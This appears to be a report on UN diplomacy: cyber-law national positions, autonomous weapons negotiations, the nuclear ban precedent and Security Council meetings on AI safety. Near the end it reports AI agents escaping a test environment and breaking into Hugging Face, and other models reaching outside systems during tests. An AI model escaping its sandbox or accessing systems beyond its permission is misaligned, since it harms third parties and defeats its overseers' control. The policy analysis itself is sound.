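International law forbids intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself, such as its taxes or elections. Reading a state's files doesn't coerce it, so the answer depends on whether sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, is a separate rule that an intrusion can break. If it is, Toravia can demand reparation and take countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes to the intruder. If it isn't, Toravia can do little more than complain and expel some diplomats.

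Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law had no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. Britain repeated in the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) that sovereignty was too general a concept to support a specific ban that went further than non-intervention. The African Union (AU) took the opposite view in January 2024, saying that a state breaches sovereignty whenever it enters another state's systems without permission, however little harm it does. Canada accepts that sovereignty is a rule, but not that an intrusion with negligible effects breaks it.

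Toravia's lawyers would therefore have a case under the African position but not under the British or Canadian one. States that spy on foreign networks have an obvious interest in the British position, and states that are more often targets have an interest in the African one. But the split is not simply between rich and poor countries. *International law*, a chapter by Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists Austria, France, Japan, Brazil and Viet Nam among the states that told the UN sovereignty was a binding rule.

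### Closed groups, then an open one

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998. From 2004 the Assembly gave it to groups of governmental experts, in which 15 to 25 governments met in private and had to agree on every word. Four of the six groups produced a report. The 2013 group agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, which Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) calls a breakthrough. The next group added eleven voluntary norms in 2015, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The 2017 group produced no report, partly because its members could not agree on how the law applied.

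The United States then wanted another expert group, while Russia wanted an open-ended working group that any member state could join. The Assembly set up both, and they ran at the same time. The first working group met from 2019 to 2021, and a second held eleven sessions between December 2021 and July 2025.

The chair of the second group, Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor, sent delegations a list of questions before each session. For the March 2023 session, he asked how the Charter's principles, including sovereignty, applied to cyber operations. Fifty-nine states spoke about law at that session, up from 42 at the previous session of the same kind a year earlier. The questions were probably one reason for the increase.

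An open group also makes it easy to stay silent. Dozens of delegations attended the open sessions without ever speaking about law, whereas in a group of 25, people notice when an expert has nothing to say.

### Who answered

Gronke and Steinbrecher counted the states that published a first position each year.

| | 2012–18 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
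| New national positions | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The peak in 2021 came from the last expert group, which invited its members to submit their views for the official compendium. Fifteen of the 25 member governments did so, and ten of them, including Brazil, Kazakhstan and Kenya, were stating a position for the first time. Two other members, China and France, published theirs separately. By December 2021, 17 of the group's 25 governments had a position, compared with six of the other 168 UN members.

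Part of this gap reflects who was in the group. The five permanent members of the Security Council always had a seat, and other governments had applied for one because they cared about the subject. But Kazakhstan and Kenya were not leading cyber powers, and without a seat they would probably not have published anything in 2021.

The second working group made the same request to every state several times, with no deadline or form to fill in. Of the 170 states that had no position when it began, twelve published one before it ended. The UN's request was not the only prompt for some of these states. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals locked its government's computers, and published its position the following year. Ireland published its position two years after a similar attack on its health service.

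The response has been uneven across UN regional groups. The table sorts the 37 states by group and counts the United States with the Western states.

| Regional group | By December 2021 | Added by June 2026 | Total | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 12 | 6 | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 2 | 6 of 23 | 26% |
| Asia-Pacific | 5 | 3 | 8 of 54 | 15% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 3 | 4 of 33 | 12% |
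| Africa | 1 | 0 | 1 of 54 | 2% |

Africa's figure changes greatly if regional positions count. The AU's common position covers all its 55 members, and the European Union's declaration of November 2024 covers 27, twelve of which have no position of their own. National and regional positions together cover 102 UN members, 65 of them only through a bloc. As in the pandemic talks, outsiders cannot tell how many of those 65 governments worked through the questions themselves. The AU also asked its members to consider writing national positions, but none has published one since.

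The count of published positions also leaves out governments that have views but have not set them out in a single document. Malaysia spoke about law 27 times in the second working group, Mexico 24 times and India 20 times, and none of them has published a position. Denmark has published one and spoke twice, though the EU and the Nordic states often spoke on its behalf. In 2023 five states submitted a paper on points of law where they thought governments were converging. By July 2025 the paper had 21 sponsors, and 12 of them, including Egypt, Fiji and Viet Nam, had no published national position. Sponsoring a text on specific legal questions is a fairly demanding commitment, so more than 37 states probably have a view.

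### How a government writes one

Two guides describe how governments develop a national position. UNIDIR's *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024) sets out ten steps, based on advice from officials of 19 states that had already published one. The officials met in Geneva in January 2024 to share their experience. CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, by Kubo Mačák, Talita Dias and Ágnes Kasper, draws on meetings in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington with 77 officials from 46 states. CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and the foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan helped to run the project.

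Officials begin by deciding what the position should cover, which depends on the threats their country faces and on its foreign policy. They then find out who else in the government has a stake in the position, and train those people if necessary. The drafters read other states' positions, UN reports and academic work, and consult the other ministries. Some countries need cabinet or parliamentary approval. Finally, the government decides whether to publish the text, and in which languages.

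The Czech foreign ministry wrote the country's position with the defence ministry and the national cyber agency, according to CIHOL's *Czech Republic publishes position paper on the application of international law* (2024). The position covers eleven issues and builds on academic projects such as the Tallinn Manual, a study by international lawyers of how international law applies to cyber operations. France's armed forces ministry, which also runs cyber operations, published the French position itself. Its lawyers will therefore find the text harder to ignore than one written by diplomats.

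Ministries in the same government can want different answers. If Toravia's intelligence service reads a neighbour's email, it will not want the foreign ministry to declare that every intrusion is unlawful. It would rather the ministry said nothing, or kept the text vague enough to leave the service's options open. In September 2025, Kasper told a Council of Europe committee of legal advisers that governments hold back for reasons including the wish to keep "policy and operational flexibility", secrecy, a lack of trained people and a lack of political will. Large powers can be vague too. According to EU Cyber Direct, China accepts that the Charter's principles apply to cyberspace but is reluctant to say how.

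Preparing a position can take years. Botswana told the working group in spring 2022 that it was preparing one, and Spain said the same in December 2023. Neither had published a position by June 2026. The Czech Republic published a statement in 2020, four years before its full paper. A ministry can shorten the work by covering only a few topics at first, as the officials in Geneva recommended to states with little capacity.

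Poorer governments have often had outside help. Canada funded and helped organise a training programme for diplomats, experts and government lawyers while the AU was preparing its common position, and the United States funded UNIDIR's compendium. Donors might use such programmes to spread their own reading of the law, and several states told the working group that training had to be neutral. The AU still disagreed with Canada on sovereignty, rejecting the minimum threshold of harm that Canada supports. Extracts in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *State responsibility* show that the AU also placed the burden of proof on any state that accuses another of a cyber operation. Australia, Denmark and France, by contrast, maintain that an accuser has no legal duty to publish its evidence.

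This is good evidence that capacity-building can produce national, or at least regional, expertise, because the people it trained reached a conclusion their sponsor disliked. Drafting a position can also build expertise within a government. The officials in Geneva said that drafting showed them who in their government worked on the subject and made ministries settle on one interpretation. Their account may be biased, since they had all finished a position and had reason to think the effort worthwhile, but a government could hardly write eleven sections of legal argument without someone learning the subject.

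Officials at the handbook's meetings were often more worried about having no position than about taking the wrong one, because other states might read their silence as consent. Some said cyber law gave them a chance to be "lawmakers" rather than "lawtakers", and others feared rich countries would otherwise settle the rules. Their concern has a legal basis, since customary international law develops from what states do and what they say they are obliged to do. Most officials thought a precisely worded position carried some legal weight, though very few thought it bound the state that issued it.

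A government can't count on the same incentive with catastrophic AI risk. Cyber lawyers were interpreting the UN Charter, which every state had already accepted, but no comparable text covers how companies should test frontier models. Kasper also noted that states do not seem to publish positions this broad in any other field.

### Fellowships and who spoke

Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom set up the fellowship for women in international security and cyberspace in 2020. It trains women diplomats and pays for them to attend the talks in New York. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) report in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* that women made 37 percent of the interventions at the second working group's first session and 55 percent at the sixth. Their share stayed above half until the group finished.

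Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit the fellowship with a direct role. Their institute trains the fellows, so it is not neutral, but the claim is plausible because an extra trained diplomat gives a small mission another person who can speak. The figures do not show whether a fellow wrote her statement or read one her capital had sent.

More African states also took part. Between 10 and 12 spoke at most of the early sessions, and as many as 22 did at the busiest one. Much of the rise came in 2023 and 2024, when the AU was preparing and publishing its common position with Canadian support, so not all of it can be attributed to the fellowship. Slightly fewer Latin American, Caribbean and Western states spoke in the last year.

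The number of states that spoke about law at the ordinary sessions rose from 44 in 2021 to 59 in 2023 and was still 59 in 2025. The rise from 44 at the first session to 73 at the last overstates the increase, because the last was a negotiating session, and those always drew more speakers.

The speeches changed more. In 2021 most delegations repeated that international law applied. Two years later many were discussing how particular rules applied to specific examples, such as whether interfering with an election by computer counts as unlawful intervention. By then UNIDIR had begun running exercises in which diplomats applied the law to an invented incident. China and Russia sponsored one in November 2023 alongside France, Germany and Britain, and states with very different views praised the method. Canada and the Czech Republic said that capacity-building had improved the debate. Canada had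 paid for some of that capacity-building, but the growing list of sponsors on the convergence paper also suggests that the debate improved.

Five more governments (Fiji, Malawi, Mauritius, Senegal and Vanuatu) announced in 2025 that they were working on national positions. If all five finish, the number of African states with a national position will rise from one to four.

### The permanent mechanism in 2026

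The working group's final report, which every state accepted in July 2025, reflected almost none of this and relied largely on language from earlier reports or the Charter. It confirmed that state sovereignty applies to what states do with computers, but did not settle whether an intrusion like the one in Toravia would breach it. It recorded only that states had expressed different views on state responsibility and the laws of war. China, Cuba and Russia had resisted any mention of the laws of war, arguing that it would turn cyberspace into a battlefield. Others replied that those laws exist to protect civilians, whether or not anyone approves of the war.

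The states also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which holds a plenary meeting every year and a review conference every five years. At its first session, in March 2026, states elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair. Russia did not oppose her but complained about the procedure behind her candidacy, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). The session ended without agreement on the agenda.

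Delegations adopted an agenda at the first full plenary in July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes further disputes over whether López could choose the diplomats who lead the thematic groups, and over governments that had blocked outside organisations from attending. Many speakers warned that AI makes it faster and easier to find and exploit software weaknesses, though some did not want to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements.

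The mechanism has two thematic groups, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and one on the basic capacities states need to protect it. They were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December. Russia and Iran had wanted a group on international law, while the United States, Canada and France preferred to address it across all discussions. International law therefore has no group of its own, and took up part of one day at the July plenary. Publishing a position remains voluntary. Decisions need consensus, and Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that the mechanism could stall as the working group did if states treat consensus as unanimity.

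### Did the norms change what states do?

The record since 2015 is discouraging. On 23 December that year, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the expert group's report, which included a norm against damaging critical infrastructure. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia, which had been a member of the expert group, denies responsibility.

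Other powers that had accepted the norms prepared to attack infrastructure. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid. In 2024 the United States and four allies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, but China denies this. Placing code in a grid does not damage it, so a lawyer could argue that neither government broke the norm.

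Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, concludes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the work on norms. The UN OEWG's *Draft Final Report* (2025) also notes "rising concerns" about malicious use by states and others.

A fair test would also include the operations that governments considered and dropped, which stay secret. Military lawyers in France or the Netherlands may well have vetoed a plan because of their country's published position. But a government can avoid new limits by writing a position that permits what it already does, as Britain's does for intrusions without coercion. Governments that publicly blame another state for an attack also seldom name the legal rule that state broke, even when their own position sets out the rules in detail.

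The process did lead to one practical measure, a global directory of officials whom states can contact during a cyber incident. The UN ran a simulation to help countries use it. Unlike most of the norms, the directory gives governments a specific task, which is to appoint someone to respond when other states make contact.

A better example of restraint came from outside the UN. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The American security firm FireEye found the following year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials said China had resumed the thefts. The agreement was between two governments and covered one kind of theft, and Obama had been preparing sanctions on Chinese firms in case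 Xi refused.

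## Autonomous weapons and the limits of majority positions

Far more governments have taken a position on autonomous weapons than on cyber law, and most of them want a treaty. Several of the strongest military powers do not want one, and by December 2026 negotiations on a treaty had not begun.

An autonomous weapon, once launched or switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The crew decides where to send the Harpy but not which radar it hits. The pilot of an ordinary armed drone picks each target on a screen. New software can let some of these drones choose their own targets, so an inspector could not tell from the outside whether a drone is autonomous.

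### Consensus in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) explains this problem and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting it.

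The consensus rule is meant to bring in the countries that own the weapons, since a treaty does little without them and they are more likely to join if nobody can outvote them. But the rule also lets a government take part for years without intending to agree to anything.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair circulated a draft and revised it from session to session. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to the AFP report in Geo News' *UN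 agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and reaching that agreement had taken them twelve years.

### The General Assembly's votes

More than 60 UN members have never joined the Convention. In 2023 Austria and other supporters of a treaty took the subject to the General Assembly, where no single country can block a resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly confirms it some weeks later.

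| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

Support for the resolutions has therefore been high from the start and has hardly changed. Small changes in the totals mean little, because they partly depend on which states were present for the vote. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that in 2024 Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted in favour in the full Assembly after not doing so in committee, which accounts for the whole increase from 161 to 166.

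The opponents changed more. Computer Weekly reported that in the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, while China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. India moved to abstaining in 2024. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states also abstained that year, and had good reason to avoid limits on weapons that might help them against Russia. The United States voted in favour in both years, then joined Russia in voting against in 2025. On the same day, the two countries also opposed two resolutions on other military uses of AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

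### Who answered the Secretary-General

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons and report back. It also asked him to invite views from regional organisations, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2024 governments sent 58 replies, some of them joint, for just over 70 countries. Another 33 came from the Red Cross and other organisations. The United States, Russia, India and Israel replied, as did small states such as Kiribati. Governments favoured some kind of ban or regulation in 47 of their 58 replies.

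About half as many countries answered the request as had voted to make it. Even so, roughly twice as many answered within a few months as have published a position on cyber law since 2012. The question was easier, since a government could reply in two pages that it wanted humans to stay in control. The request also had a deadline, unlike the one from the second cyber working group.

The 2024 resolution added two days of consultations in New York, the first talks on the subject open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025. They could discuss human rights, ethics and the danger that armed groups would acquire the weapons, as well as the laws of war, which had been the main topic in Geneva. The meeting was informal and could not make decisions, and half the UN's members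 did not attend.

Later that year the Assembly called on the Geneva group to finish its draft with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists the 21 states that proposed the text, including Austria, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. The supporters of a treaty were evidently not a regional bloc, but they had sent the question back to the forum where any opponent could block it.

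### How many want a treaty

At the first Geneva meeting in 2014, five states called for a ban on autonomous weapons: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican. By 2020, about 30 had done so. By 2025, campaigners counted more than 120 that supported a treaty of some kind. Part of this growth comes from counting support for any treaty rather than only for a ban, since a government may want to restrict autonomous weapons without banning them.

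During the review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The lower number does not show that support fell, since the Convention has only 128 parties. Support for a specific text has clearly grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, Automated Decision Research found.

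| What governments did | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the Assembly's resolution | Autumn 2026 | 163 |
| Supported a binding instrument or were open to one | November 2026 | 98 |
| Accepted the chair's draft as a basis for negotiations | September 2026 | Over 70 |
| Sent the Secretary-General written views, alone or jointly | 2024 | Over 70 |
| Wanted negotiations to finish within a year | November 2026 | About 12 |

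Fewer governments commit themselves as the question gets more specific. A vote for more talks is weak evidence of a national position, so 163 is a poor estimate of how many governments have decided what they want. A better estimate is between 70 and 100.

Even support for a ban can mean very little. China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons. But it described these as weapons that nobody can stop once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that can learn to exceed what their makers intended. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and China could build most other autonomous weapons without contradicting this position.

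### Existing law or a new treaty

Opponents of a treaty make a serious legal argument that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties apply to every weapon, including those invented after governments accepted the rules. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review whether using each new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out reviews anyway. In 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive requiring senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

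American diplomats have also argued that autonomy can protect civilians, because a weapon that recognises its target more accurately can carry less explosive. If they are right, more civilians would die under a broad ban. Jurist reports that at the November conference the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions, while Russia said existing law covers the technology. Russia had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. India has objected that a treaty is premature and that talks in New York would duplicate those in Geneva. Israel has also said that existing law is enough.

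Suppose the army of Toravia, an invented country, launches a drone over a valley and sets it to destroy armoured vehicles for six hours. In the fourth hour an armoured ambulance drives in, and the drone destroys it. A defender of existing law would ask what the commander knew at launch. If ambulances were likely to come through, the attack was probably unlawful, and Toravia should already have discovered in its review that the drone could not recognise them.

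Those who want a treaty reply that the commander could not have known what the valley would look like four hours later, and that a court would struggle to hold anybody responsible. A treaty could limit the drone to half an hour, or to areas without civilians, or require somebody to watch it and be able to call it back. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed rules of this type and bans on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or are designed to attack people.

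Existing law prohibits the worst uses, but it leaves each government to decide how much uncertainty its commanders may accept. National reviews don't settle this, because governments rarely publish them and only about twenty countries are known to carry them out regularly. The case for a treaty is therefore stronger on the content of the rules than on enforcement. Parties would struggle to prove that a rival's drone had chosen its own target, and a government that complied could be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

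The war in Ukraine has made this disadvantage more alarming. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front. People still steer most of these drones by radio, but jamming can cut the link, so both armies want drones that can finish an attack without an operator.

### Where the positions came from

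Campaigners started earlier than most governments. In November 2012, human rights groups published their first long report calling for a ban, and the following April they formed an international coalition. In May 2013, Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, asked governments for a moratorium. Later that year, at France's initiative, the parties to the Convention agreed to hold the first talks.

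The wording of government statements is better evidence of influence than this order of events. A small British organisation, Article 36, began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats from dozens of countries later adopted it. Many governments have also come to favour banning some autonomous weapons and restricting others, as the ICRC does. Finnemore found similar borrowing from UNESCO in the founding documents of science councils, but on autonomous weapons governments borrowed mostly from outside the UN.

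Regional conferences then gave many states without a position an easy way to take one. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments in February 2023, and more than 30 of them endorsed a communiqué calling for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. The Philippines held a meeting for Asia and the Pacific in December, and Sierra Leone held one for West Africa in April 2024. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone were among the 21 states that proposed the Assembly's 2025 resolution. Governments that already care about the issue are more likely to offer to host a conference, but hosting also gives officials a reason to learn the subject and a text to defend afterwards. For states that only endorsed a communiqué, the endorsement is as weak a sign of national expertise as the regional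 positions on pandemics and cyber law.

National expertise explains fewer of the positions, though the Netherlands is an exception. In 2015, two permanent advisory bodies on foreign policy and international law gave its government a detailed report on human control over autonomous weapons, and Dutch diplomats have led the Geneva drafting since 2024. But the United States, Russia and Israel have some of the most experienced weapons designers and military lawyers in the world, and all three oppose a treaty. Their interests probably explain this better than their knowledge. A country with no autonomous weapons programme gives up very little by supporting limits, just as the permanent members of the Security Council gave up little by adopting Resolution 1540.

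Few, if any, of the states calling for a treaty have passed a law binding their own armed forces to the limits they want everyone to accept. They could do so without Russia's agreement, but most would rather wait until their rivals accept the same limits.

### The November 2026 review conference

In 2023 Secretary-General Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for binding rules by 2026. They repeated the appeal on 25 August 2026, and The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that governments had still taken no action. The best remaining chance was the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres urged delegates by video to move towards negotiating "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

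Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because of a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the whole week in informal session.

A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed in the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty, but other accounts agree about the result.

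By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. On Friday a new version offered a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that meant. Overnight the majority gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but both phrases were gone by half past three. Russia had reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

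Under the final text, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after it is drafted. Even a successful draft would therefore come two years after the Secretary-General's 2026 target.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. A diplomat quoted in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that it "remains a possibility".

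The 2023 mandate had the experts formulate the elements of an instrument, and they now have to elaborate the instrument itself, which is a small change. Between the two mandates, the Assembly voted four times, dozens of governments sent their views and dozens more came to support the draft. This probably made it harder for the United States and Russia to refuse any further work. It did not make either of them accept a treaty, because under consensus a government in the minority can block one even if its position is unpopular.

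Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to seek binding rules outside the Convention if the next two years produce nothing. They have done this before with cluster munitions (bombs that scatter many small explosives over a wide area). After talks under the Convention stalled, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in 2007, and they adopted a ban the next year without the United States, Russia or China.

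### The nuclear ban as a precedent

Governments have also banned a weapon without any of the countries that own it. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in New York. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that did, voted against the treaty, and Singapore abstained. The General Assembly had called the negotiations, and its rules allowed a vote, so no single country could block the text.

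The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. They may not make, possess, host or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anybody else to do so. They must also help people in their territory harmed by nuclear use or testing. Supporters can point to some influence beyond the member states, because some investors sold their shares in companies making nuclear weapons, though these investors usually had other reasons as well.

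The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has not reduced any arsenal. Britain, France and the United States announced on the day of its adoption that they did not intend ever to join. China's stockpile grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. The treaty's supporters never expected quick disarmament. They hoped to make nuclear weapons less acceptable over decades, and it is too early to judge whether they will succeed. Many of the 122 states that voted for the treaty have not joined it, which suggests that some found it easier to vote for the text than to accept its obligations.

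The treaty banning nuclear weapons did more to make undecided governments examine their position than resolutions on autonomous weapons have. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, then commissioned an inquiry into what joining would mean for its defence. The inquiry advised against signing in January 2019, and the government announced that July that it would not sign for the time being. Switzerland also voted in favour, asked officials from several ministries to study the consequences, and has stayed out so far. Both decisions disappointed campaigners, but each government had to answer a definite question, whether to join, and did so by consulting its own experts and publishing its reasons. Few governments have done the same after voting for a resolution on autonomous weapons.

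A treaty on autonomous weapons without the big powers might matter more in practice than the nuclear ban has. Almost none of the 122 states that backed the nuclear ban could have built a nuclear weapon soon, whereas many supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty can already buy or build armed drones. The treaty would restrict weapons their armies might use, so some of the 98 supporters would probably hesitate to sign.

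## Artificial intelligence at the UN, 2023 to 2026

The UN discusses weapons and civilian AI in separate meetings, although Guterres pointed out in July 2026 that armies now use the same models and chips as everyone else (*Setting the Scene*, an automatic UN transcript). Catastrophic AI risk belongs mostly to the civilian talks, because private companies build frontier systems for general use. Those talks began in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made such systems familiar to diplomats. Since then the UN has set up a scientific panel and an annual conference, and the Security Council has held several formal meetings on AI, but the UN has asked relatively little of governments.

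### How the Security Council's subject narrowed

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea and France followed.

| Date | Presidency | Outside briefers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | AI in general |
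| 19 December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Benefits and dangers for peace and security |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Yejin Choi (Stanford) | Military AI, disinformation and unequal access, with loss of control as one risk among several |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Safety of frontier AI |

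Speakers raised a wide range of issues at the Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", while China did not want it to become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Zeng raised the possibility of human extinction. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the atomic energy agency and the climate science panel among the possible models.

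The second meeting, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, covered opportunities and dangers, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. One of the two outside briefers, LeCun, is among the best-known critics of the idea that AI could escape human control.

At the third meeting, Guterres set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent rules, reliable information during conflicts, and help for countries with little AI capacity. Choi talked about smaller models and neglected languages. Only Bengio dwelt on losing control of AI itself, which he listed with malicious use and the concentration of power. He says in the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) that AI might surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years, and that governments should plan for losing control of it even if the probability is small.

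A year later, loss of control had gone from a few minutes of one speech to a main subject of the meeting. Much of this change was due to incidents during AI testing. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests.

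### What the four briefers proposed

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the September 2026 meeting. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry. Holbrooke and Gore had needed a similar argument to bring AIDS before the Council in 2000, because the Council deals with war.

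Bengio said the leading companies admit to catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions". He told ambassadors that the companies could slow down if they chose to, and he called for governments to license frontier AI. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

Altman, whose company had built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, said that nobody should build a system without strong evidence that people can monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share newly found weaknesses. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he also told the Council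 that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

Amodei said badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Besides the ban on AI-made biological weapons, he wanted countries to be able to assess frontier systems and verify one another's commitments. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security.

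Delangue, who spoke for the company that had been attacked, was the least alarmed of the four. He warned against science-fiction imagery and said the greatest danger was an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions and wanted more open-source AI.

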